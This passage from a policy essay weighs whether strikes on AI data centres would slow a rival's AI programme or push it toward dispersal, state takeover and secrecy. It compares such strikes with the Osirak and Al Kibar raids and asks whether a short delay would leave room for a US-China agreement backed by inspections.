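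The same fear would lead to dispersal. The United Arab Emirates was already considering it a few months after Iran damaged Amazon data centres. A developer that spread its training over many places would lose some efficiency, but it would no longer have one building worth bombing. Iraq lost years by switching to an unfamiliar method, whereas an AI developer could continue on other machines with the same method, staff, software and checkpoints.

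State takeover is the most likely of the three in China, where the government already directs much of the construction of computing centres, but it is also plausible in the United States. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress has not had a foreign attack to persuade it, but a strike on an American cluster could win support for that proposal, much as the Osirak raid seems to have won government support for Iraq's scattered weapons research.

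Unlike Iraq, Syria apparently gave up after it lost its reactor, which suggests that a strike does not always make a country try harder. China is like Syria in that its AI industry still depends partly on foreign chips and memory, which other governments could restrict further after a strike. But China has far more money and engineers than Syria had, it has a domestic chip industry, and it would not be trying to hide a treaty breach. Both the United States and China are more likely to respond as Iraq did than as Syria did.

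A secret, military programme would also carry a greater risk of losing control of a superintelligence, which is the danger that worries many supporters of strikes. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race encourages developers to neglect safety, and a programme that had just survived an attack would be racing under extreme pressure. A strike meant to prevent a rival from losing control might make that outcome more likely.

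### Whether a short delay could be enough

The best reply to all this is that a strike only has to delay an AI programme long enough for negotiations, not stop it. Bush and Olmert thought about Al Kibar in terms of years, because plutonium production is slow. In AI, a few months could change the situation completely. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. If the gap is still about that size, a six-month delay to the American programme would close it and remove the prospect of American domination that might have led China to attack.

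Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show the Americans how seriously it took the danger while leaving time to negotiate a settlement. He thinks a country frightened enough to attack would probably agree to limit its own AI development in return, which would make an American government more willing to slow down. He also argues that Americans care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, so they might want such a deal anyway.

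This is the strongest case for a limited attack, and the arithmetic of the 90-day run partly supports it. A developer with half its computing left would lose about five weeks, and one with none left would lose a year or more. Diplomats have sometimes reached agreements in five weeks. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, although that dispute was over missiles that both sides could see and count.

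The argument's weakness is that it depends on how the struck country uses the delay. The attack would destroy much of the trust the attacker needed for an agreement. Any agreement to slow down would also need inspections, because each side would fear that the other was training in secret, and Delaney thinks a lasting arrangement depends on them. The simulation's author worries that the struck country would spend the delay trying to win the race or to escape inspections it had accepted under threat of force. If it had already moved its work underground, inspectors would have a harder job than before the strike.

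The Osirak raid is not an encouraging precedent. It may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years, but no government used that time to negotiate an end to Saddam's nuclear ambitions, and most assumed he had none left. An attacker hoping to do better would have to offer a deal that included limits on its own AI programme that the other side could check. It could also make that offer before bombing anyone, while the clusters were still in known places and their owners had less reason to hide them.
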